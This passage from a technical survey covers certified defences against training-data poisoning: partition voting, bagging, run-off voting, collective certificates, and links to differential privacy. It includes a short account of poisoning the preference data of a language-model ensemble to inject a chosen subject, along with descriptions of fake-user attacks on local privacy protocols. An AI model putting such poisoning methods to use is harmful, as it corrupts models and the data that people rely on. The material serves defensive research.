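Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes, runs out of data even sooner. Gosch and colleagues found that with 281 parts, each sub-model has only four labelled papers on average, fewer than the number of classes, and the certificate can still cover at most 140 relabelled papers. With 80 parts, the vote is right for about 40% of the papers, compared with about 79% for one model trained on everything. Splitting the links between papers works no better. Beyond about 50 parts, hardly any papers in a part are still connected, and the sub-models do no better than a model that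 ignores links and so needs no certificate against poisoned ones.

The amount of computation depends on the size of the sub-models. Wang and Feizi trained DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so they divided the width by √k to keep the total roughly constant. With k = 16, training took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-width model. Classifying the 50,000 test photographs took 119 seconds instead of 15, because every sub-model has to process every photograph. With k = 16, the certificate can cover at most 8 changed records out of 1.28 million.

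### The variant for relabelling attacks

Levine and Feizi's Semi-Supervised DPA, a variant for attackers who can change only labels, lets every sub-model learn from all the images. It first trains a network on all the images without their labels. For CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR, which learns to recognize altered copies of the same image. The defender then uses the network to compute a list of features for each image, only once. Each sub-model is a linear classifier trained on these features and the labels in its own part.

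In the variant, the defender can also sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts almost exactly equal in size. Ordinary DPA must not do this. It is safe in the variant because the attacker cannot add, remove or alter an image, so the order never changes. Gosch and colleagues state the general rule that a record's assignment may depend on the record itself and on any data known to be clean, but not on other records that the attacker might change.

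A changed label affects one part, so the proof and the formula stay the same, with R now counting label flips:

| Dataset | k | Ceiling (k/2) | Accuracy of one sub-model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 125 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
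| MNIST | 3,000 | 1,500 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 200 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, the earlier smoothing method for label flips had a median of 175, and it worked only with linear classifiers.

Most of the jump from 9 to 392 comes from the shared features. Little of it comes from the way of counting, because the pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and changes at most one vote in ordinary DPA too. With 1,000 parts, each sub-model has about 50 labelled photographs. It is right 23% of the time when trained on those alone and 76% of the time with the shared features, so the defender can use many more parts before the sub-models become too weak. On MNIST, where 50 images are enough for a fairly good sub-model, the variant raises the median for k = 1,200 only from 448 to 485.

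Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of one label per part, using 13,007 parts to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. An algorithm first sorts the images into two clusters without using labels. Each sub-model then uses its single label to decide which cluster contains the 1s. The vote is right for 95.5% of the test images, and every correct prediction has a certificate against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The method depends on the two digits falling into separate clusters, because the labels are used only to identify which cluster is which digit.

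These larger radii all depend on the images being clean. If an attacker can insert a single image, the certificate guarantees nothing, because that image may change the shared features and therefore every sub-model.

### The assumption that one record changes a vote

The theorem treats each sub-model as a black box and assumes that one poisoned record can switch its vote to the strongest competing class. This is plausible for a sub-model trained on 20 records, but much less so for one trained on 5,000.

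In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label flips it takes to change each sub-model's vote, rather than assuming a number. They then find the fewest flips an attacker would need to change the ensemble's prediction. For one kind of idealized, infinitely wide network on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. The standard formula could never certify more than 5 flips with 10 parts. The result shows that heavy partitioning is sometimes unnecessary, but it doesn't improve on the best figure for the dataset, since both medians are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with 1,000 parts.

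Actual attacks may also fail well outside the certified range. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 language models that vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). The attack manipulated 10% of the preference data used to tune the models, to inject a chosen subject into their output. When the subject was Trump, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a single model and less than 2% against the ensemble. A vote among 20 models can never have a certified radius above 10, and once poison has reached most of the parts, the theorem no longer guarantees the result. The ensemble's resistance must therefore come from something outside the proof, and an attack designed to defeat the vote might overcome it.

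## Can an ensemble tolerate more poisoned records without more data?

DPA's certified radius depends only on the winning class's vote lead over the runner-up. The proof doesn't use how sub-models that voted for other classes would choose between those two, and it assumes that every poisoned record reduces the lead by the full two votes. Later methods use more of the information an ensemble already produces, so they can certify robustness to more poisoned records with the same training set.

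### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Bagging, an older way of building an ensemble, trains each sub-model on a random sample of the training records and takes a vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging has a robustness certificate without modification.

Each sample consists of m records, drawn one at a time from all N records, so the same record can turn up twice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a sub-model trained on a random sample predicts the most likely and the second most likely class. If an attacker replaces R records, a single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − R/N. The probability that a sample contains at least one is therefore

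$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)^m$$

For CIFAR-10, Jia and his coauthors used samples of 500 records out of 50,000, so ten replaced records reach 9.5% of the samples. The other samples give the same sub-models as before. In the worst case, every affected sample used to produce a vote for the top class and now produces one for the runner-up, so p₁ falls by q and p₂ rises by q. The prediction is safe as long as 2q is less than p₁ − p₂, or

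$$R < N\left(1 - \sqrt[m]{1 - \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}}\right)$$

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.24, the radius is 19 replacements. The corresponding formulas give 30 if the attacker can only insert records and 44 if the attacker can only delete them. A DPA ensemble with the same vote shares and 500 records per part has 100 parts and a lead of 36 votes. Its radius is 18 insertions or deletions, which covers only 9 replacements.

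In theory, then, bagging is the stronger method. But nobody knows p₁ and p₂, because there are far too many possible samples to train on all of them. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 sub-models and calculate confidence limits from their votes. They allow a total probability of 0.1% that any of the 10,000 test images receives a wrong radius, and divide it among all the images and classes, which makes the limits for each image very wide. If 600 of the 1,000 sub-models choose the top class and 240 the runner-up, the lower limit on p₁ is about 0.51 and the upper limit on p₂ is about 0.32, and the radius drops from 19 to about 10. The guarantee also covers only those 10,000 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* points out that in a deployed system, the total probability of error keeps growing as new inputs arrive.

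The same paper reports that DPA certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned records and about 34% against 20, while bagging certifies less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20. Part of this gap arises because bagging's figures count a replacement as one change and DPA's count it as two, so DPA certifies about 34% against 10 replacements. On MNIST, bagging certifies 91.1% against 100 changes of any kind. DPA with 1,200 parts certifies 92.11% against 100 insertions or deletions, but 86.45% against 100 replacements. The two methods also used different networks, so these results don't show which is better against replacements.

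Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with DP-SGD (ε = 0.3) at telling handwritten 1s from 7s. With 50 poisoned records, bagging certified 96.95% of the test images and DP-SGD certified none. DP-SGD's result is zero because the group-privacy bound on expected accuracy shrinks by a factor of e^15 after 50 changes, so it does not show that 50 poisoned records would ruin the private model.

Drawing the samples once and treating them as fixed, in order to avoid the confidence limits, can give a much weaker certificate than splitting the records into separate parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculated certificates for fixed samples, using 50 samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 records each. At R = 5 the certified accuracy was zero, compared with 58.64% when a hash function assigned the records to 50 separate parts. A record appears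 in one sample on average, but a couple of dozen of the 50,000 records will appear in six or more. An attacker who knows the samples can poison five of those records and reach more than half of the sub-models.

### Reusing each part in several sub-models

Jia and his coauthors prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p₁ and p₂ alone without assuming something about the learning algorithm. Finite Aggregation avoids this limit by also using information about which sub-models cast which votes. It reuses records, as bagging does, but a fixed rule assigns every record to the same number of sub-models.

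A hash function splits the training set into kd parts, and the defender sends each part to d of the kd sub-models. Each sub-model trains on d parts, or 1/k of the data, the same share as in DPA. The method is identical to DPA when d = 1.

The paper illustrates the benefit with a small example. In a DPA ensemble of six sub-models, three vote for "cat" and the others vote one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned record can switch a "cat" vote to "dog" and produce a 2 to 2 tie. In the alternative, the defender uses twelve parts and twelve sub-models, and each part goes to two neighbouring sub-models. The vote shares are the same, with six votes for "cat" and two for each of the others, and every second sub-model votes for "cat". A poisoned record now controls two sub-models, but only one of them was voting for "cat". At worst, it turns one "cat" vote and one "deer" vote into "dog",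 which leaves "cat" ahead by 5 to 4.

In general, a poisoned part can cost the winner c two votes of its lead over a rival c′ for each sub-model that votes c, one vote for each that votes for a third class, and nothing for those that already vote c′. The total for part j is

$$\text{cost}_j = \sum_{i \text{ uses } j} \left(1 + \mathbb{1}[i \text{ votes } c] - \mathbb{1}[i \text{ votes } c']\right)$$

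The certificate holds for R changes if, for every rival, the R largest reductions that single changes could make in the winner's lead add up to no more than that lead. As usual, a rival that wins ties is first given one extra vote. In the example, the lead is four votes and the largest reduction is three, so one change is certified and two are not. The sum can count a sub-model twice when two poisoned parts feed it, so even this certificate is somewhat pessimistic.

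The method's possible gain over DPA depends on the winner's lead. If the winner leads by a share g of all votes, poisoning one part can reduce the lead by d(1 + g) votes on average, so the radius is at most kg/(1 + g), compared with kg/2 for DPA. With k = 50 and a lead of 20%, this bound is 8, compared with 5 for DPA. With a lead of 80%, the gain is smaller, 22 compared with 20, because almost every part then reaches only sub-models that vote for the winner.

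The measured gains on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. With k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.44% to 50.31% at R = 10, but only from 19.36% to 19.93% at R = 20. The radius grew for about 38% of the test images, usually by one record. Clean accuracy stayed at about 70%. The method requires d times as much training. For k = 250 and d = 16, *Run-Off Election* reports 47.3 hours on one graphics card, versus about 3 hours for DPA.

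### A second round of voting

In the previous section's example, 30 of 50 sub-models vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 8 vote for other classes. DPA does not use those eight votes. But a classifier gives a score to every class, so each of the eight sub-models also ranks "cat" and "dog" relative to each other.

The Run-Off Election method uses these preferences in a second round of voting. In the first round, every sub-model votes for the class it scores highest, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, every sub-model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If seven of the eight prefer "cat", the second round ends 37 to 13. The lead grows from 18 votes to 24, so this round can withstand 12 poisoned records instead of 9 (assuming that "cat" wins ties).

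The defender has to certify both rounds, because the attacker now has several ways to win:

- **Reverse the second round.** Switching 13 votes from "cat" to "dog" makes "dog" the winner.
- **Eliminate "cat" in the first round.** Two other classes must both overtake it. Suppose "deer" has five of the eight remaining votes. Every vote taken from "cat" can go to "dog" or to "deer", but not to both, so the attacker has to split the effort. It takes 15 changes: 4 votes to "dog" and 11 to "deer" leave each of them with 16 and "cat" with 15.
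- **Replace the runner-up.** The attacker can lift "deer" past "dog" and then have it beat "cat" in the second round. If "cat" would beat "deer" by 38 to 12, this takes at least 14 changes.

An attacker needs at least 13 changes to alter the prediction, so the certified radius is 12, compared with 9 for the plain vote. If the eight sub-models had preferred "dog", however, the margin would have been smaller in the second round than in the first. *Run-Off Election* acknowledges that scores from sub-models that rank neither class first may be unreliable, and clean accuracy can fall slightly. On traffic signs with 100 parts, certified accuracy at R = 5 fell from 46.16% to 46.09%.

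The method helps against larger attacks and needs no extra training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and 4.17 on CIFAR-10, and it gave similar gains when added to Finite Aggregation.

### Training several copies on each part

The paper's largest reported improvements, of 12 to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, come from combining the second round with a "boosted" version of DPA that an anonymous reviewer proposed. In boosted DPA, the defender trains d networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores, so that each group of d networks acts as one sub-model. A poisoned record still affects only one group, so the proof does not change, and averaging removes some of the errors caused by randomness in training.

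The certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 and come from *Run-Off Election*, which counts insertions and deletions. Training compute is relative to DPA with the same k.

| Method | Training cost | k = 50, R = 5 | k = 50, R = 10 | k = 50, R = 20 | k = 250, R = 20 | k = 250, R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% | 34.01% | 18.99% |
| DPA with second round | 1 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% | 37.90% | 23.16% |
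| Finite Aggregation | 16 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 19.90% | 37.56% | 21.99% |
| Finite Aggregation with second round | 16 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 22.08% | 40.71% | 26.38% |
| Boosted DPA | 16 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 25.97% | 36.41% | 21.93% |
| Boosted DPA with second round | 16 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 27.47% | 39.50% | 25.49% |

With 50 parts, boosted DPA with a second round is best at all three attack sizes. With 250 parts, Finite Aggregation with a second round is slightly ahead. The second round alone is the most efficient choice, since with 250 parts it does better than Finite Aggregation alone and needs only a sixteenth as much training.

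The number of parts, k, still matters as much as the method. At R = 20, plain DPA with 250 parts certifies more images than any method in the table with 50 parts. None of the refinements raises the limit of k/2 poisoned records.

The 27-point improvement is not in the table because it comes from a single setting, k = 50 with 32 networks per part. There, certified accuracy at R = 20 was 19.93% for Finite Aggregation, 46.95% for boosted DPA and 47.61% with the second round added, so the second round contributed less than one point. The boosted figure is odd because going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised it by 21 points, whereas the same step on traffic signs with 50 parts added less than one. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, going from 8 to 16 networks also made almost no difference. Until someone reproduces the result, the gain of about 8 points with 16 networks is a safer estimate of the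 benefit of boosting and a second round at this attack size.

### One attack against the whole test set

Certified accuracy is pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose new poison for every test input. Suppose three sub-models classify three photographs of cats:

| Photograph | Sub-model A | Sub-model B | Sub-model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | dog | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat |

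The vote classifies all three photographs correctly. One poisoned record can overturn any one of these predictions, so the certified accuracy at R = 1 is zero. But poisoning A overturns only photographs 1 and 3, poisoning B only 1 and 2, and poisoning C only 2 and 3. One photograph stays correct in each case, so accuracy cannot fall below one third with one poisoned record.

Chen and colleagues call such a guarantee a collective certificate. To compute it, they search every set of sub-models that the attacker could reach for the one that overturns the most predictions. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. They therefore split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the overturned predictions. The guarantee remains valid because letting the attacker choose new poison for each group can overstate that total but never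 understate it. If every group contains one image, the method reduces to ordinary certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, collective certificates gave these lower limits on accuracy:

| Parts | R | Separate certificates | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% |
| 100 | 10 | 45.71% | 48.41% |
| 100 | 20 | 30.08% | 33.38% |

The gains are about as large as those from a second round of voting, and they require a longer calculation but no new training. In relative terms, they can be larger for very small attacks. On Electricity, a two-class dataset, with 20 parts and one poisoned record, separate certificates allowed for 142 changed predictions out of 10,000, while the collective certificate allowed for 85. As R grows, the attacker has many more combinations to choose from and can more easily find one that damages most of the vulnerable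 predictions at once.

For R = 1, the defender can try every part. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* did this for DPA with 50 parts on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 67.85% with separate certificates and 68.79% with a joint one, and clean accuracy was 70.15%. On MNIST, separate and joint certificates gave the same certified accuracy.

A collective certificate limits how many predictions poisoning can change, without specifying which ones. Like other limits on average error, it therefore offers little protection against targeted poisoning.

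### The assumption that remains

Like DPA, all of these methods assume that one poisoned record gives the attacker full control of every sub-model trained on it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues dropped this assumption in their exact calculation for label flips, and they also certified single models without partitioning. They conclude that splitting the data does not always bring out the robustness a network already has. Their certificates cover only very wide networks, so they call for similar ones for networks of ordinary width.

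This method covers only changed labels, and the version of DPA by Gosch and colleagues, also from 2026, is for graphs, so neither changes the ranking in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

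## Are privacy and robustness to poisoning the same property?

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* connects voting among sub-models to training with noise by showing that a DPA ensemble is itself a differentially private mechanism if one sub-model, drawn at random, gives the answer. The mechanism's privacy guarantee is enough to reproduce DPA's certificate, though it is too weak to protect anybody's data.

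### DPA as a private mechanism

A mechanism can split the training set into k parts, as in DPA, and publish one part chosen at random. The paper proves that if an attack alters R parts, this mechanism is (0, R/k)-differentially private, so the probability of any outcome changes by at most R/k. Each of the other k − R parts is still published with probability 1/k, so the output distributions before and after the attack can differ only on the altered parts, which have total probability R/k.

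Because of post-processing, the guarantee still holds if the defender trains a sub-model on the drawn part and publishes only its prediction for a test input x. The probability of each class is then its share of the k votes. R changes can lower the winner's share p₁ by at most R/k and raise the runner-up's share p₂ by at most R/k, so the winner stays ahead if

$$p_1 - p_2 > \frac{2R}{k}$$

Multiplying by k gives a required lead of more than 2R votes. Apart from ties, this is the rule Levine and Feizi proved by counting votes. With 50 sub-models, 30 votes for "cat" and 12 for "dog", the gap between the shares is 0.36, so the rule certifies 8 changes. Counting votes certifies 9 if "cat" wins ties.

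The paper counts the substitution of a record as one change, but with Levine and Feizi's hash a substitution can alter two parts.

Seeing DPA as a private mechanism makes it easier to combine with other randomness. Suppose that the attacker also alters the test image, and that the defender adds Gaussian noise to the image before classifying it. If the noise alone has the guarantee δ_b against the alteration, the combination has

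$$\delta = \frac{R}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{k}\right)\delta_b$$

With probability R/k, the drawn part contains poison and nothing is guaranteed. Otherwise only the image has changed, and the noise has to mask that change. With 100 parts, 5 poisoned records and an alteration a quarter as large as the noise's standard deviation, δ_b at ε = 0 is about 0.10 and the total is about 0.14. "Cat" therefore needs a lead of 29 percentage points, compared with 10 if the image were unaltered.

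### Why this is poor privacy

With 50 parts, one changed record gives δ = 0.02. But δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of training records. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 0.02 is a thousand times 1/N.

A δ of 0.02 permits large leaks. If each of the 50,000 records described a person, a mechanism could publish 1,000 complete records on every run and still satisfy the definition, because each person's risk of exposure is only 1 in 50. Publishing a sub-model's predictions reveals less than publishing its training data. But the sub-model is trained without noise and may memorize its records, so there is a 1 in 50 chance that the drawn sub-model was trained on a given person's record and may reveal all of it.

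A poisoning certificate can still hold despite this, since it only requires that R × δ stay below half of the winner's lead. The ensemble certifies 8 changes, although its privacy is far worse than that of a properly private learner with δ = 0 and the same class probabilities, 0.60 and 0.24. For that learner, the conditions from group privacy certify 4 changes if ε is 0.1 and none if ε is 1.

Using more parts doesn't solve the privacy problem. Even with one record per part, δ is 1/N, and the published part is one person's entire record. No other mechanism with ε = 0 can do much better. N replacements can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so the probability of an outcome can differ by at most Nδ between two datasets. If δ were 0.01/N, that difference would be at most one percentage point and the output would barely depend on the data, so useful privacy needs an ε above zero.

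### Adding noise to the votes

Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) in 2017 and refined it in 2018. It uses the same kind of ensemble as DPA, with the sub-models called "teachers", but adds random noise to the vote counts before choosing the winner.

The noise is necessary because an exact vote isn't private. Suppose 25 sub-models vote "cat" and 25 vote "dog", and "cat" wins ties. If deleting one person's record switches one vote to "dog", the answer changes. Anyone who knows all the other records can then tell from the answer whether that person's record is in the data. The probability of "dog" goes from 0 to 1, which violates differential privacy for every finite ε unless δ is 1. The same applies to any deterministic rule whose answer depends on the data.

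Changing one part moves at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every count makes each answer (ε, 0)-differentially private. In the vote of 30 to 12, with ε = 1, "dog" overtakes "cat" about 0.03% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times as large and this happens 29% of the time.

Adding noise to the vote doesn't make it more robust. The noise has the same distribution for every class, so the class with the most votes is still the most likely winner, and an attacker still has to overturn its lead. However, the noise can make a single answer wrong even without an attack.

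Every answer from the noisy vote adds to the total ε, so PATE uses the vote to label only a limited number of public examples. It then trains a new model on those labels and releases that model. Users can query it any number of times without adding to ε, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. The 2018 version also does not label examples on which the teachers disagree too much.

A method can be robust to poisoning without being private. Privacy does provide some robustness, though, and for certain statistical problems the two requirements are about equally hard to meet.

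### Private estimators are robust

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, trace the connection to a 2009 paper by Dwork and Lei, who observed that private algorithms are robust and gave a general method for turning robust algorithms into private ones.

In statistical estimation, we draw n records independently from a distribution to estimate one of its parameters, such as its mean. An estimator is robust if, with high probability, its error stays below a limit α even after an adversary replaces a given number of records.

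Suppose a private estimator with δ = 0 exceeds the error limit with probability β on clean data. By group privacy, replacing R records can raise this probability to at most e^(Rε)β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.0001, the probability stays below 1% for up to 46 replacements, or 0.46% of a dataset of 10,000 records. Work on robust statistics usually aims for a much stronger guarantee, which holds when a fixed share of the records is corrupt, however large the dataset.

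Georgiev and Hopkins observed in *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) that a private estimator can reach that level if it almost never fails on clean data. If β in the example were e^(−200) instead of 0.0001, the estimator would withstand 1,953 replacements, or almost 20% of the data. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best private estimators often have a low enough failure probability if running time doesn't matter, but that most of those that run in polynomial time don't.

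Georgiev and Hopkins also gave what Asi and colleagues describe as evidence that some private estimation tasks are computationally hard. A fast private estimator with a tiny failure probability would also be a fast robust estimator. If researchers believe that a problem has no fast robust estimator, they therefore have reason to doubt that it has such a private one.

### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

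A robust statistic, such as the median, isn't automatically private. If an adversary replaces 50 of 101 ages, the median still lies within the range of the 51 unaltered ones. But the exact median is one person's age, so publishing it isn't private.

Asi and colleagues make a robust estimator private with the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. For every possible output t, let len(t) be the smallest number of records that someone would have to replace for the estimator to return t. The mechanism then draws its output at random, with

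$$\Pr[t] \propto e^{-\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{len}(t)/2}$$

Suppose that five people have each age around the median, which is 40, and that the person in the exact middle is the third of the five 40-year-olds. Raising the median to 41 takes three replacements, and every further year takes five more. With ε = 1 the mechanism behaves as follows:

| Published age | Replacements needed | Probability |
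|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 67% |
| 39 or 41 | 3 | 15% each |
| 38 or 42 | 8 | 1.2% each |
| 37 or 43 | 13 | 0.1% each |

This is private because changing one record changes len(t) by at most 1 for every t. Each term e^(−ε·len(t)/2) and the sum of these terms then change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

The mechanism is accurate because the underlying estimator is robust. If the estimator were an ordinary mean of unbounded values, replacing at most one record could produce any output, so there would be almost no basis for selecting one output over another.

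The same idea works for DPA's vote if a class's score is the number of votes that would have to switch for it to win. In the vote of 30 to 12, with "cat" winning ties, "dog" needs 10 switched votes. With ε = 1, the weight of "dog" relative to "cat" is e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the mechanism answers "cat" about 99% of the time. A larger certified radius would make a wrong answer rarer at the same ε.

Asi and colleagues prove that the mechanism is accurate if the original, deterministic estimator withstands at least this many replacements:

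$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d \ln\left(\frac{B}{\alpha_0} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

Here d is the number of parameters to estimate, B is the maximum size of the estimate, and α₀ is the precision at which the mechanism distinguishes outputs. If the robust estimator has error at most α with probability 1 − β, the private one has error at most 4α with probability at least 1 − 2β.

With ε = 1, β = 0.01 and B a thousand times α₀, the estimator has to withstand 24 replacements for a single parameter, about 1,400 for 100 parameters, and about 14 million for a million parameters. The last figure is far more than the number of records in most image datasets, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a typical neural network.

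For one parameter, the two theorems together nearly close the circle. Asi and colleagues show that the smallest error any ε-private estimator can achieve equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error achievable when an adversary replaces about (log n)/ε records. The result has several conditions:

- The parameter lies in a known, bounded range.
- ε is well above (log n)/n.
- Even without privacy or an adversary, the error is not vanishingly small.
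- The best robust error varies continuously with the permitted failure probability.

The failure probabilities on the two sides may also differ. With d parameters, the match weakens by a factor of roughly d.

This is an equivalence between how hard two problems are. It doesn't make every robust estimator private, as the exact median shows.

Hopkins and colleagues discovered the same construction independently and worked out more of its limits. Its basic form needs parameters in a bounded range and can be impractically slow, because the mechanism has to go through every possible output and compute how many replacements each would take. They made it run in polynomial time for estimating the mean and covariance of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, starting from robust estimators based on sum of squares, an optimization technique. These private estimators need close to the fewest possible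 samples and tolerate a nearly optimal share of corrupted records.

Without a known range for the parameters, δ has to be positive and the robust estimator has to satisfy a stronger condition. Ordinary robustness concerns datasets that start as honest samples from a reasonable distribution, but privacy has to hold for every dataset, because even a bizarre one contains people's records. Hopkins and colleagues therefore require the estimator to be stable around any dataset for which it returns an answer, and allow it to reject the rest. Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release method (2009) handles the same problem by checking privately whether the data are safe before it answers. According to Asi and colleagues, the error of propose-test-release is about 1/ε times that of their own method.

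The conversion can also require more samples than necessary. Hopkins and colleagues consider estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian to within α in every coordinate. For fixed ε, the number of samples the general theorem requires includes a term proportional to d/α. An analysis of one specific robust estimator reduces this term to about d^(2/3)/α. Knowing only how much error an adversary can cause is therefore not always enough to get the best private estimator.

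Because these theorems concern average-case estimation and not single predictions, they don't predict how many poisoned records a given private classifier can withstand.

### One calculation for both guarantees

Sosnin and colleagues connect the two properties in a way that applies to individual predictions. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, bounds a model's parameters throughout training for every permitted change to the data. These bounds define a region containing every model the attacker could cause. If all models in the region give a test input the same label, that label is certified against poisoning. When the permitted changes are deletions, the same bounds show how far the model could move if people asked to have their data removed.

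The bounds also help with private prediction, where the defender trains an ordinary model and adds noise to its answers, as PATE does with its votes. Sosnin and colleagues argue that such methods often add too much noise because they scale it to the global sensitivity, the largest effect one record could have in any dataset. Changing one record in the actual dataset would leave many predictions unchanged.

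Adding noise only to predictions that look unstable isn't safe, because the amount of noise would itself reveal something about the data. Sosnin and colleagues build on a method from 2007 by Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, called smooth sensitivity. It looks at how sensitive a prediction is on every other dataset D′ as well, and gives less weight to datasets that are further away:

$$S(D) = \max_{D'} \; e^{-b \cdot d(D, D')} \cdot \mathrm{LS}(D')$$

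Here d(D, D′) is the number of records in which the datasets differ, LS(D′) is the largest effect that one further change to D′ could have, and b is a constant that depends on the privacy level.

A certificate limits this quantity directly. Suppose a prediction between two classes, coded as 0 and 1, has a certified radius of R replacements. One further change can then flip the prediction only on datasets at least R replacements away, so S(D) is at most e^(−bR). With b = 0.2 and R = 10, this bound is 0.14, compared with a global sensitivity of 1, so the defender can use about a seventh of the noise. The privacy guarantee covers only the noisy answers, not the model itself, so the defender must not publish the model's parameters.

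### When participants add the noise themselves

So far, a trusted party has held all the records and added the noise, which is called central differential privacy. Stronger privacy can make poisoning easier under local differential privacy, where participants don't trust the collector and so randomize their own data before sending it. Google has used this approach to collect the default homepages of Chrome users, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis.

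*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studies attackers who register fake users to make an item look popular. In kRR, one of the protocols it attacks, each user reports either their true item or a random other one. With 100 items and ε = 1, an honest user reports the true item with probability 2.7% and each of the others with probability 0.98%. To estimate the true frequency of an item, the server subtracts 0.98 percentage points from its share of reports and divides the result by the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.017, so each report for an item adds about 59 users to its estimated count.

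A fake user doesn't have to randomize anything and can simply report the target item. Suppose that 5% of all users are fake and that they promote an item with a true frequency of 1%. The formulas of Cao and colleagues give these increases in its estimated frequency, in percentage points:

| ε | Fake users lie but add the noise | Fake users skip the noise (kRR) | Fake users skip the noise (OUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
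| 4 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 293 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 768 | 25 |

In the OUE protocol, users send one randomized bit for every item. OUE is less vulnerable here, but fake users can promote several items at once by setting several bits. In both protocols, fake users gain more from skipping the noise as ε falls, because the server amplifies the reports more to correct for the honest users' noise.

An estimate above 100% would look suspicious, and the server can rescale the results. When the attackers promoted ten items through OUE, rescaling cut the total increase from 158 percentage points to 46, and a detector for unusual reports removed almost all of the increase. Against a third protocol, OLH, the attack still gained 43 points after both countermeasures. In a related task, where the server only looks for the most popular items, an attacker controlling 5% of the users could push ten randomly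 chosen items into the top 15. Fake accounts are also cheap, with the study citing prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account.

Federated learning has the same weakness if the participants add the noise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong et al., 2025) describes a protocol in which each client reports every model parameter as one of two extreme values, chosen at random so that the average is correct. If parameters can lie up to r from the centre of their permitted range, the extremes are 2.2r from the centre at ε = 1 and 20r at ε = 0.1. An honest client's large errors cancel out over many reports, but a malicious client can send the extreme it prefers every time, and the server can't reject that value because honest clients send it too. In other protocols, malicious clients can skip both the noise and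 the limit on gradient size.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that every locally private protocol in which users send their reports without further interaction is vulnerable to manipulation. When privacy is strong or the data can take many possible values, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the users can completely hide the true distribution. Protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can still differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation.

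These results are consistent with the theorem that central privacy limits poisoning, because that theorem concerns an attacker who changes a record before the algorithm adds noise. Local privacy gives the same protection against participants who lie about their item but then follow the protocol, and in the table their gain stays at 5 points for every ε. A fake user who skips the noise replaces the randomized report itself. Local privacy limits what an honest report reveals about its sender, but it doesn't limit how strongly the server's result may depend on one report.

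If a central curator counts the items and then adds noise, a fake user can raise an item's count by only 1, whatever the value of ε. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend cryptographic techniques that reproduce central privacy without a trusted curator.

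## Do privately trained models resist actual poisoning attacks?

A certified radius is a lower bound on the poisoning that a model can withstand, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For models trained with DP-SGD, these bounds are usually far apart.

### Clipping and noise against older attacks

At each training step, DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C and then adds Gaussian noise. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of this noise divided by C. Clipping limits how far one record can push the model, but training without the noise is not private, because ε is then infinite.

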